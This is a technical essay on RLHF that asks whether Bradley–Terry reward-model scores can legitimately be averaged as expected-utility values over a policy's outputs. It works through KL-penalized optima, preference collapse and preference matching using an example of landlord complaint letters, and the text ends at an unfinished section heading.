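# Bradley–Terry scores as expected-utility values over stochastic outputs

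## Comparison scores, expected reward and utilities for gambles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its outputs and use them to train a "reward model" that gives each output a number. Finally, they optimize the language model to produce outputs with high numbers.

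The reward model's scores describe how often people choose one output over another. The optimizer averages these scores, but averaging is meant for a different kind of number, the utility that decision theorists use to describe which gambles a person would accept. Decision theorists have known for about a century how to measure that utility by asking people about gambles. It is not obvious that choices between two finished outputs measure the same thing.

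### The Bradley–Terry model

An output, throughout, is one complete response to a prompt. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed that each item in a set of comparisons has a positive strength w, and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability

P(i ≻ j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

An output of strength 3 beats an output of strength 1 three times in four. It is usually more convenient to write each strength as the exponential of a score, w = exp(r), where r can be any number, positive or negative. The same model then reads

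P(i ≻ j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The odds that i beats j are w_i / w_j, so the difference r_i − r_j is the logarithm of those odds. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 2 means about 7.4 to 1.

Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Doubling all the scores, however, would turn an 82% chance of winning into a 95% chance, so choice data determine the size of the differences as well as their order. That size depends on how consistently people choose.

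*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives the standard derivation of the formula. A person comparing two outputs has a fixed utility for each. Random noise, drawn independently from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, is added to each utility, and the person picks the output with the larger total. Gumbel noise yields exactly the logistic formula. Economists call this a random utility model. The name can be confusing because the model involves no gambles. The randomness is in how the person chooses, and they get a definite output whichever one they pick.

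To fit a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an output y. The training data are pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Each pair contributes the loss

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

and minimizing the total is the same as finding the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. A gap of 1.5 in the right direction costs 0.20, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 1.70. If annotators pick one output over another 82 times in 100, these costs balance when the gap is about 1.5. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, observe that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed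 features, the whole exercise is ordinary logistic regression on differences between features.

The labels are coarse. Some early projects let annotators answer on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert they still trained the reward model on a plain chosen-or-rejected label. One such label gives only ordinal information, that one output is at least as good as the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) attributes the magnitude of the difference to the assumed link between probabilities and score gaps. It also points out that many datasets contain a single label per pair, and that an unconstrained model could keep improving its fit to such labels by pushing the gaps towards infinity. The gaps stay finite only if annotators disagree about similar pairs or the developers limit the training in some way.

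### The policy objective

A language model does not have one fixed answer to a prompt. It samples. The formal object is a policy, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines in the standard way as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Optimization looks for the policy π that maximizes

E over prompts x of [ E over outputs y drawn from π of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

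The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs, and the second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average under π of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. The reference policy π_ref is typically the model before this stage, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty: without it, the policy would drift towards outputs that exploit weaknesses in the imperfect reward model. The penalty also keeps the optimal policy spread over many outputs, with odds that depend on the gaps between their scores.

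For a single prompt, the first term is the sum over outputs of π(y|x) · r(x, y). Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, or gamble. A policy is a gamble over outputs, and the user who sends the prompt receives one draw from it. The expected-utility rule is to rank gambles by the average of a number attached to each outcome. So the objective uses r as a utility for gambles, whether or not anyone collecting the comparisons intended that. Aouad and colleagues make this reading explicit by writing the objective as the users' expected utility with a KL penalty.

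### Which numbers can bear averaging

If numbers only give the order of outcomes, their averages cannot determine which gamble is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order and gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

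In their 1944 book on the theory of games, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started instead with a person's preferences between gambles. They asked when those preferences could be reproduced by assigning a number to each outcome and ranking gambles by their average number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) presents a version with four conditions, or axioms.

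- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the first gamble is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Toss a coin. If heads brings the same prize in both cases, only what follows tails should decide between them.
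- Continuity: given a good, a middling and a bad gamble, some mixture of the good and the bad is exactly as good as the middling one.

Continuity is the axiom people tend to object to, because it rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson mentions the objection that nobody would stake their life against £10 at any odds, and replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. For those who still want to treat some outcomes as infinitely bad, Shakerinava and colleagues replace the single utility with a list of numbers, compared entry by entry as in a dictionary.

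The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a number u for each outcome such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. They are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means the only allowed changes are multiplying them all by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to them all. These changes preserve the ranking of gambles because the probabilities in each gamble sum to 1, so replacing u with a·u + b, where a > 0, turns every gamble's average into a times the old average plus b.

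A game theory textbook by Bonanno (2015) proves the other half by contradiction. Suppose two utility functions for the same person are rescaled so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1, but they still disagree about some outcome in between, which has utility 0.6 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst is then as good as the outcome in between under the first function but better under the second, so the two functions cannot both describe the same person's preferences. Squaring the utilities or taking their exponentials therefore generally misrepresents preferences over gambles, even though either operation can preserve the order of the sure outcomes.

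The same method can be used to measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who finds Bangkok for certain just as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This 3/4 is the traveller's indifference probability for Bangkok, which is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that makes the gamble exactly as good as the middle outcome for certain. Bonanno notes that finding a complete utility function for m outcomes takes at most m − 1 questions, one for the ranking and one for each outcome strictly between the best and the worst.

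In all of this, preferences come first and utility summarizes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the theory can also be used in the opposite direction, taking utilities and probabilities as given and deriving from them what one should prefer. RLHF uses the theory this way when it ranks policies by their scores, so the ranking is justified only to the extent that the scores can be treated as utilities.

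### Money has a scale of its own, and outputs do not

Attitudes to risk are usually introduced through examples about money, which can mislead. Bonanno considers a gamble that pays $30 with chance 1/3, $45 with chance 5/9 and $90 with chance 1/9, for an average of $45. A person who prefers $45 for certain is risk-averse, one who is indifferent is risk-neutral, and one who prefers the gamble is risk-loving. Expected utility theory describes all three attitudes by the shape of u as a function of dollars. If u is the square root of the amount, an even chance of $0 or $100 has an average utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain. A person with this utility function would therefore prefer any sure sum above $25 to the gamble, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. The downward bend in the graph of u represents this risk aversion.

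Describing risk aversion as a curve in the utility function requires a quantity to plot utility against, such as dollars, where $50 is halfway between $0 and $100. Outputs have no such quantity. No piece of text is the average of a bad reply and an excellent one, so nobody can be offered the choice that defines risk aversion for money, between a gamble and its average for certain. Whether a person's utility for outputs is "curved" therefore has no answer until someone supplies a scale for the outputs.

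The indifference probability determines how far up the interval from the worst output to the best a middling output lies. It is also the only form in which an attitude to risk over outputs can be stated. Somebody who would give up the middling output only for at least a 60% chance of the best one, and the worst one otherwise, is more cautious about that trade than somebody who would accept a 20% chance. The caution might reflect a high opinion of the middling output or a dislike of gambling. These two explanations can't be distinguished from the probability alone, and the vNM theorem doesn't require the distinction.

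### Three outputs

Suppose a user asks for a letter of complaint to a landlord. Output A is curt and misses the point, output B is adequate but dull, and output C is excellent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to annotators' choices gives the outputs scores of 0, 1.5 and 4.

| Output | Score r | Strength w | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | – | 18% | 2% |
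| B | 1.5 | 4.5 | 82% | – | 8% |
| C | 4 | 54.6 | 98% | 92% | – |

Suppose the scores are exact and, for now, there is no KL penalty. A policy that always writes B has an average score of 1.5, while a policy that writes A or C with equal probability has a higher average of 2. More generally, a policy that writes C with probability p and A otherwise has an average score of 4p. This equals 1.5 at p = 0.375, so averaging the scores implies an indifference probability of 0.375 for B. At p = 0.4, the user gets the useless letter 60% of the time, but the policy's average score of 1.6 is still higher than the score for writing a decent letter every time.

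Perhaps it is. A user who can press a button and ask again might be glad of the gamble. But take a person whose indifference probability for B is 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 1 this person's utilities for A, B and C are 0, 0.6 and 1, the coin toss is worth 0.5, and B for certain is better. This person ranks the three letters in the same order as someone who is risk-neutral in scores, meaning someone who ranks gambles by their average score and by nothing else. The two disagree only about the gamble. (Even the percentages in the table cannot settle which of them the annotators resemble, since other scales can fit the same choices.)

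The usual justification for averaging is the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) theorem. Lambert writes that, in theory, it gives the designer "license to construct such functions". *Lecture 8*, Lambert's set of slides accompanying the book, describes the theorem as the result RLHF relies on to justify a scalar reward, but then argues that its conditions mostly fail in practice. According to the slides, people's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the interface frames the choice, can be cyclic when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that a single number collapses into one.

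Those serious complaints concern annotators who violate the axioms, but a more elementary difficulty would remain even if every annotator satisfied all four. The theorem takes rankings of gambles as its input, whereas an annotator in the usual interface sees two finished responses and picks one. Aouad and colleagues, who appeal to a theorem about vNM utilities to justify averaging across users, acknowledge in a footnote that their utility is over deterministic outcomes, while the theorem's is over lotteries. The figure of 0.375 for output B is a claim about which gamble someone would accept in place of a decent letter, but annotators in the usual interface don't choose between, for example, B for certain and a coin toss between A and C.

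## When the spacing between scores changes the optimal policy

Scores can imply an indifference probability that nobody holds without changing the optimal policy. Suppose the complaint to the landlord is the only prompt, the scores of 0, 1.5 and 4 are exact, and there is no KL penalty. The policy's average score is 1.5·π(B) + 4·π(C). A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest number, so the optimal policy writes C every time. Replacing the 4 with 1.6 or 400, or applying any other increasing transformation to the scores, makes no difference because C still has the highest score. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this for language models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and call it "almost trivial". Their proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over outputs and that training finds the best one.

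A policy that always writes C also suits the person who would give up B only for at least a 60% chance of C. Their attitude to gambles doesn't matter here because C is certain. It matters when something prevents the policy from writing C every time, which in practice is usually the KL penalty or a model that can't produce its best output for every prompt at once.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

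For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where both sums run over outputs y and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard derivation of the optimum. Add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to enforce the constraint, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

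r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Collecting everything that doesn't depend on y into one constant c gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

The objective is strictly concave in π, so this is the only maximum. The formula multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

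Suppose the reference model writes the curt letter A with probability 0.6, the dull letter B with probability 0.3 and the excellent letter C with probability 0.1. The optimum depends on β as follows. The last column is the average score minus the penalty.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Optimum, β = 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
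| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.978 | 3.94 | 2.86 |

With a heavy penalty, the useless letter is still the most common. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the ratio of an output's new probability to its reference probability is always higher for outputs with higher scores. At β = 4, this ratio is about 0.76 for A, 1.11 for B and 2.08 for C. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the unpenalized one, which always writes C.

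Changing the scores to 0, 2.4 and 4 preserves their order and the top and bottom values. These are the utilities of the person with an indifference probability of 0.6, rescaled to the same range. At β = 1, the optimum changes from 0.08, 0.18 and 0.74 to 0.06, 0.35 and 0.58. The new spacing nearly doubles the share of adequate letters, but it would have made no difference without the penalty.

A policy trained without the penalty and stopped early still depends on the spacing between scores. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), under idealized learning dynamics the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities evolves linearly in their reward difference. If the rate is constant, after training for a time t the odds of C against B are the reference odds multiplied by exp( t(r_C − r_B) ), with time measured in suitable units. This is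 the penalized optimum with β = 1/t. The policy would stop depending on the spacing only if it were trained to convergence, when it would output only C.

### What β can absorb

The scores enter the formula only through r/β, so multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Xiao and colleagues use this equivalence in their experiments by dividing the learned reward by β and treating the result as the reward. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because it multiplies every term in Z by the same factor.

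The size of Bradley–Terry scores depends on how consistently people choose, but a developer can correct for a uniform change in scale by adjusting β. If tired annotators had produced log-odds half as large for every pair, halving β would give the same policy. Aouad and colleagues rely on this when they try to recover a population's average utility only up to a positive multiple, which is enough to determine the class of policies a developer can reach by tuning the penalty. The unit of vNM utility is also arbitrary, so on a single prompt, searching over β is equivalent to searching over units.

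The proportions between the gaps are another matter. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimum gives

β [ log( π*(C)/π_ref(C) ) − log( π*(B)/π_ref(B) ) ] = r_C − r_B,

and the same holds for B and A. Dividing one equation by the other cancels β and leaves

(r_C − r_B) / (r_B − r_A) = 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67.

The two differences in log-ratios are 0.625 and 0.375 at β = 4, and 5 and 3 at β = 0.5. Their ratio is 1.67 for every penalty β. This ratio equals (1 − p)/p, where p is the implied indifference probability, so p = 0.375 gives 1.67 and p = 0.6 gives 0.67.

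So tuning β cannot turn the policy for one of these people into the policy for the other. With scores of 0, 1.5 and 4, raising β to 1.3 makes the optimal policy produce C 58% of the time, the same rate as the more cautious person's policy at β = 1. But it produces the useless letter 16% of the time, compared with 6% for the cautious person's policy. Comparing the two policies only by how often they produce an excellent letter would miss this difference.

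### A risk-seeking formula from a linear objective

The value of the objective at the optimum has a simple form, and it is easy to misread. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes this identity as the core observation behind direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Averaging both sides over outputs drawn from π* turns the first term on the right into β times the KL divergence, which is exactly the penalty. Subtracting the penalty leaves β log Z, so the best achievable value is

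β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ],

where the average is over outputs from the reference policy.

In economics, the expression β log E[exp(s/β)] is also the certainty equivalent of a gamble for a person whose utility for an amount s is exp(s/β). The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the gamble. The exponential bends upwards, so this person is risk-seeking. The reference policy's scores average 0.85, but their certainty equivalent at β = 1 is 2.00. When β is large, the certainty equivalent is close to the average plus the variance divided by 2β, so it rises with the spread of the reference policy's scores. At β = 4, this approximation gives 0.85 + 1.55/8, or about 1.04, and the exact value is 1.08.

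The objective is linear in the scores, so it is not risk-seeking. The 2.00 is the value of the best policy that training can reach from the reference policy, after subtracting the penalty for the change. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its value is its average score, 0.85. Spread in the scores helps because the optimizer can move probability from bad outputs to good ones, whereas a risk-seeking person accepts the bad draws for the sake of the good ones. If every output scored 0.85, moving probability would gain nothing, and the optimal value would also be 0.85.

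We also can't infer anything about the annotators' attitude to risk from the formula. The developers choose β, which sets the penalty, often after the annotators have finished, and adjusting it doesn't change how the annotators feel about risk.

The optimal value, β log Z, works as a pass mark. The optimum multiplies an output's reference probability by exp( (r(y) − β log Z)/β ), so outputs that score above β log Z become more common and outputs that score below it become rarer. At β = 4 the pass mark is 1.08, and the dull letter B, which scores 1.5, becomes slightly more common. At β = 1 the pass mark is 2.00 and B loses about 39% of its probability, even though it is much better than what the reference model usually writes.

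### Near-unanimous choices

The more lopsided the choices between two options, the larger the gap between their scores. A 90% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 2.2, a 99% chance to 4.6 and a 99.9% chance to 6.9. Each further nine adds about 2.3, without limit.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) question whether it is sensible to maximize the expected Bradley–Terry score. They show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, an output's score equals its average log-odds of beating outputs from a fixed comparison policy, up to an additive constant. The objective therefore rewards raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

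Suppose 99% of choices favour B over A, and 99% favour C over B. The two score gaps are equal, so the implied indifference probability for B against a gamble between A and C is 0.5. If the second figure is 99.9% instead, the implied probability falls to 0.40. The chance of the worst letter that a user supposedly accepts therefore depends on whether annotators prefer B to C once in a hundred comparisons or once in a thousand, and a hurried annotator clicking the wrong button could easily account for the difference.

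If everyone always chooses y over y′, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite score gap, so the penalty stops working and the optimal policy gives y′ no probability, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that small samples make this worse, because a true preference of 80% can easily look unanimous. With three labels that happens about half the time, since 0.8 cubed is 0.51. They think standard RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward models underfit, whereas DPO has no separate reward model to protect it in this way.

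Relying on underfitting is awkward, though, because the gaps at the top of the scale then partly reflect how the developers trained the reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) limits score gaps explicitly by adding a KL term to reward model training that restrains their growth as preference probabilities approach 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prefer to replace log-odds with a bounded quantity. Both approaches require someone to choose how much value to assign to the last percentage point of agreement.

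### Preference collapse and preference matching

The exponential in the optimal policy also magnifies the majority's lead when raters disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers a prompt with two outputs, each preferred by some share of raters. The optimal policy produces each output with probability proportional to its reference probability times (its share of raters)^(1/β). The paper reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If raters split 80/20, β = 0.1 and the reference policy favours neither output, a 4 to 1 preference among raters becomes odds of about a million to 1 in the optimal policy.

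Slocum and colleagues also imagine a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, with four answers supported by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. If those shares are proportional to the Bradley–Terry strengths and the reference policy gives each answer equal probability, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the most popular answer more than 99.99% of the time. It can also choose one of two synonyms nearly every time when people barely care which is used. In the stories Slocum and colleagues sampled from a DPO-trained model, the doctor tended to have the same name.

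Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences, preference collapse. They emphasize a different cause, the reference policy. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, and the reference model already recommends apples 90% of the time. At β = 1 the odds multiply to 21 to 1, so the optimized model recommends apples about 95% of the time. When they sampled two outputs for each prompt in their experiments, one was usually overwhelmingly more probable under the reference model, although the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since each additional word lowers a text's probability.

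The reference policy's influence is clearest when scores tie. If two excellent letters have equal scores and the reference model writes one nine times as often as the other, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every β. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, so a better optimization algorithm won't prevent it. They write that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together define the target distribution for training.

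Calling this a bias assumes that some other distribution is right. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, in which the policy should write each output y with probability exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)). If we count only the times the policy writes one of two given outputs, each output's share then equals the probability that people choose it over the other. For the three letters, the policy would write A 1.7% of the time, B 7.5% and C 91%.

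They then work out which penalty would have this policy as its optimum. Let the objective be the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) for some unknown function R. Setting derivatives to zero, as before, gives

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) + λ = 0.

Under preference matching, r(y) = log π(y) plus a constant. Since R + πR′ is the derivative of πR, the condition becomes (πR)′ = −log π + constant, and integrating gives

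R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms average to constants under the policy, so they don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Preference matching therefore requires adding the entropy to the average score with a weight of 1. The usual KL penalty does the same only if β = 1 and the reference policy gives every output the same probability, which no real language model does.

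When first tried on a small model, OPT-1.3B, the entropy term led to text with a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, and values in the thousands mean gibberish. Nearly all possible strings of text are meaningless, and a bonus for spreading probability across outputs gives them some of it. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to outputs that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and used the ordinary penalty for the rest. With this change, the mismatch between the policy's relative frequencies and the reward model's preferences, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, which is still far from a match. In the best Llama-2-7B run at β = 1, the average output length also rose from 108 to 254 tokens.

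Slocum and colleagues make the KL penalty more flexible by splitting it into an entropy bonus with weight α and a separate penalty with weight β for outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). At α = 1 the policy reproduces people's choice shares, weighted by the reference policy, and at α = β the method reduces to ordinary RLHF. In their experiments, values of α between these two gave the best results. They suggest that noisy labels are one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and much of this is probably random error, so favoring the majority's choice also removes some mistakes.

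The scores can preserve the choice ratios even when the optimized policy distorts them. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, states that RLHF satisfies preference matching, but there "RLHF" refers mainly to fitting the reward model. The statement is therefore compatible with distortion in the optimized policy.

Preference matching also gives log-odds a job for which they are certainly suited. The exponential of a Bradley–Terry score is, by definition, proportional to an output's share of the choices, so if the goal is to reproduce those shares, the spacing is right by construction. (The paper on outcome-level collapse proposes a correction that makes probabilities proportional to rewards. Applied to the strengths, this would be preference matching. Applied to the scores, it would depend on an arbitrary zero: A would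 have probability 0 as things stand, and 28% if somebody added 10 to every score.)

But this does not justify treating the scores as utilities. Under the expected-utility rule, a mixture is never better than the best output in it, so a user who just wants a good letter gains nothing from receiving A 1.7% of the time. Matching needs a different justification, such as fairness to people who disagree or the value of variety. Xiao and colleagues want it only for prompts with no single correct answer.

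### Many prompts and one model

So far the policy has been free to choose any distribution for each prompt. Liu and colleagues describe how RLHF is commonly simplified to a contextual bandit, in which prompts are independent and the objective averages over them. A sufficiently flexible model could maximize that average by solving each prompt separately.

Real models share their parameters across prompts, so an improvement on one prompt can make another worse. Suppose a small model must use a single style for all formal letters. An elaborate style gives an excellent letter for half the prompts and a useless one for the other half, while a plain style always gives an adequate letter. With the same scores as before, the elaborate style averages 2, like the coin toss over A and C, and the plain style scores 1.5, like B for certain. The policy need not be random here, because a person who doesn't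 know which kind of prompt they will send still faces the gamble. The example also has no KL penalty.

Raising one prompt from B to C adds 2.5 to the total score, and letting one fall from B to A subtracts 1.5. Maximizing the average score therefore justifies up to 1.67 demotions for each promotion. For the person with an indifference probability of 0.6, a promotion adds 0.4 in utility and a demotion subtracts 0.6, so each promotion justifies at most two thirds of a demotion. Training on the scores would therefore produce a different model from training on this person's utilities, even though both rank the letters in the same order.

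Trades between prompts also bring back the problem of units, because a single β could absorb the unit for one prompt but not a different unit for each. An improvement that 99.9% of annotators recognize raises the score by 6.9, while one that 80% recognize raises it by 1.4. The average score therefore favours making the first improvement on one prompt over making the second on four others. The first might be the correct spelling of the landlord's name, and the second a legal point that a fifth of the annotators missed. Preferences between whole models could settle such trades, and one of the theorems in the next section starts from them, but annotators who see two replies to the same prompt don't state such preferences.

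The closed-form optimum also fails to describe the trained policy when the model has too little capacity to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with bigram policies, which choose each token based only on the previous one. The reward marks each output as valid or invalid, and the experiment compares the trained policy with a target distribution that a bigram model can't reproduce exactly. Across eight random base models with a weak penalty (β = 0.02), training raised the share of valid outputs to 99.6% by reducing their variety. The trained policy's distance from the target was 0.70, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, while another bigram policy came within 0.36. Bigram models are far simpler than today's language models, but the experiment shows that when a model can't represent the exact optimum, the policy with the best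 penalized score can be far from it even if the model could represent a closer one.

### Does repetition make averaging safe?

One could object that a developer can be risk-neutral in scores because a chatbot answers millions of prompts, so its average score will be almost exactly its expected value. Similarly, an insurance company can be neutral about the risk on one house because it insures thousands of them.

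If a policy tosses a coin between A and C a million times, the average score will almost certainly be within 0.01 of 2, but the policy will have produced roughly half a million excellent letters and half a million useless ones. The alternative is a million adequate letters. Repetition removes the uncertainty and leaves a choice between two known collections of letters, and the law of large numbers doesn't determine which collection is better.

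For the insurer the answer is obvious, because claims and premiums are both in dollars, which can be added. The same could be true of the letters if their only purpose were to recover money from landlords. Suppose that on average A recovers nothing, B recovers $600 and C recovers $1,000. Choosing between A and C by coin toss a million times would then bring in about $500 million, while sending B every time would bring in about $600 million. Repetition here justifies ranking the policies by average dollars recovered, rather than by average score. Annotators who knew all these figures could still make the choices that produced scores of 0, 1.5 and 4.

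The law of large numbers applies equally well to any other number attached to the letters, such as the chance that each letter would be chosen over A, counting A against itself as one half. The coin toss averages about 74% on this measure and the adequate letter gets 82%, which reverses the ranking given by the scores. Over a million uses, the average of this measure is just as predictable as the average score, so the law of large numbers gives no reason to adopt one ranking over the other.

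If each of a policy's outputs is compared with an independent opponent, the sum of the log-odds of winning is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning every comparison to the probability of losing every one. This quantity is well defined, but it is hard to think of anyone who would want to maximize it.

The millions of uses also belong to different people. A tenant who gets the useless letter doesn't benefit from the excellent one that a stranger received. Adding up utilities across people is a respectable moral position, and Aouad and colleagues adopt it by taking users' average utility as the goal. But their own example shows that the fitted scores can misrepresent even that average. In the example, people choose between an option and a default worth 0 to everybody. The option is worth 1 to 70% of them and −M to the other 30%. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry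 formula, with their own utilities as scores. When M is 10, the option's average utility is −2.3, yet people choose it slightly more than half the time and its fitted score is about +0.05. When M is 100, the average utility is −29.3 but the fitted score is still about +0.05, because the minority already chose the default almost every time when M was 10.

In this example, each person's log-odds exactly equal their utility, and utilities add across people by assumption. These are the most favourable conditions possible for the repetition argument. Even so, a single score fitted to everyone's choices has the wrong sign, and each further use of the resulting policy increases the total loss on average.

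## What comparisons between sure outputs determine

Fitting one score to many people's choices can go wrong because people disagree, but even one person's scores don't determine that person's preferences between gambles. Suppose one person makes every comparison, follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and satisfies the four vNM axioms when comparing gambles. With enough comparisons between finished outputs, a developer could learn this person's scores to any precision and still not know which gambles over outputs the person would accept.

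### Choices without noise

In the simplest case, an annotator always picks the better output. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a machine with two possible actions. The safe action earns a reward of 0. The risky action wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If the prize is worth 11, the risky action has an average reward of 0.5 and is better than the safe one. If the prize is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, an annotator comparing the three possible results ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. A reward model that values the prize at 9 when its true value is 11 therefore agrees with every comparison, however many are collected, but recommends the wrong action.

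Knox and colleagues explain the failure in vNM terms. Preferences between outcomes determine only their order, whereas a choice between risky actions depends on preferences between lotteries. They propose modelling annotators as judging the quality of a decision instead of its result. An annotator who judges decisions and values the prize at 11 would rather see the machine take the risk and lose than play safe. Such judgments carry information about gambles because the annotator weighs an action together with its odds. Knox and colleagues suspect people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface.

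But the two ways of judging give the same preferences for finished responses to a prompt. Knox and colleagues note that this happens when two sequences start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance along the way. Two complete letters to the same landlord meet all these conditions. The chance lies in the policy that wrote the letters, and annotators don't see the policy.

### Choices with noise

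Real annotators waver, and how often they do so gives information about the scores beyond their order. In the letters example, the rates of 82% for B over A and 92% for C over B fix the score gaps at 1.5 and 2.5. Under the logistic formula the odds multiply, so C should beat A with odds of about 4.5 × 12.2, or 54.6 to 1, which is 98% of the time. This prediction could fail, so if it holds, the developer has some reason to trust the gaps as a description of how this person chooses between letters.

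Let r be the person's Bradley–Terry score for each output. Preferences between gambles need a separate description, the person's vNM utility u. A sure output is a gamble with only one possible result, so r and u should agree about which of two sure outputs is better. If the better output is the one that wins more than half the time, u and r must put the outputs in the same order, so u = f(r) for some strictly increasing function f.

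The scores are related to the utilities only through a strictly increasing function f. The probability of choosing i over j is σ(r_i − r_j), which does not depend on f. Replacing f with any other strictly increasing function leaves the probability of every possible dataset unchanged, so collecting more of the developer's data can't favour one f over another. But it can change which of two gambles the person prefers. With three letters, f can put the utility of B anywhere strictly between those of A and C, so the indifference probability for B can be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

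### Three people who choose alike

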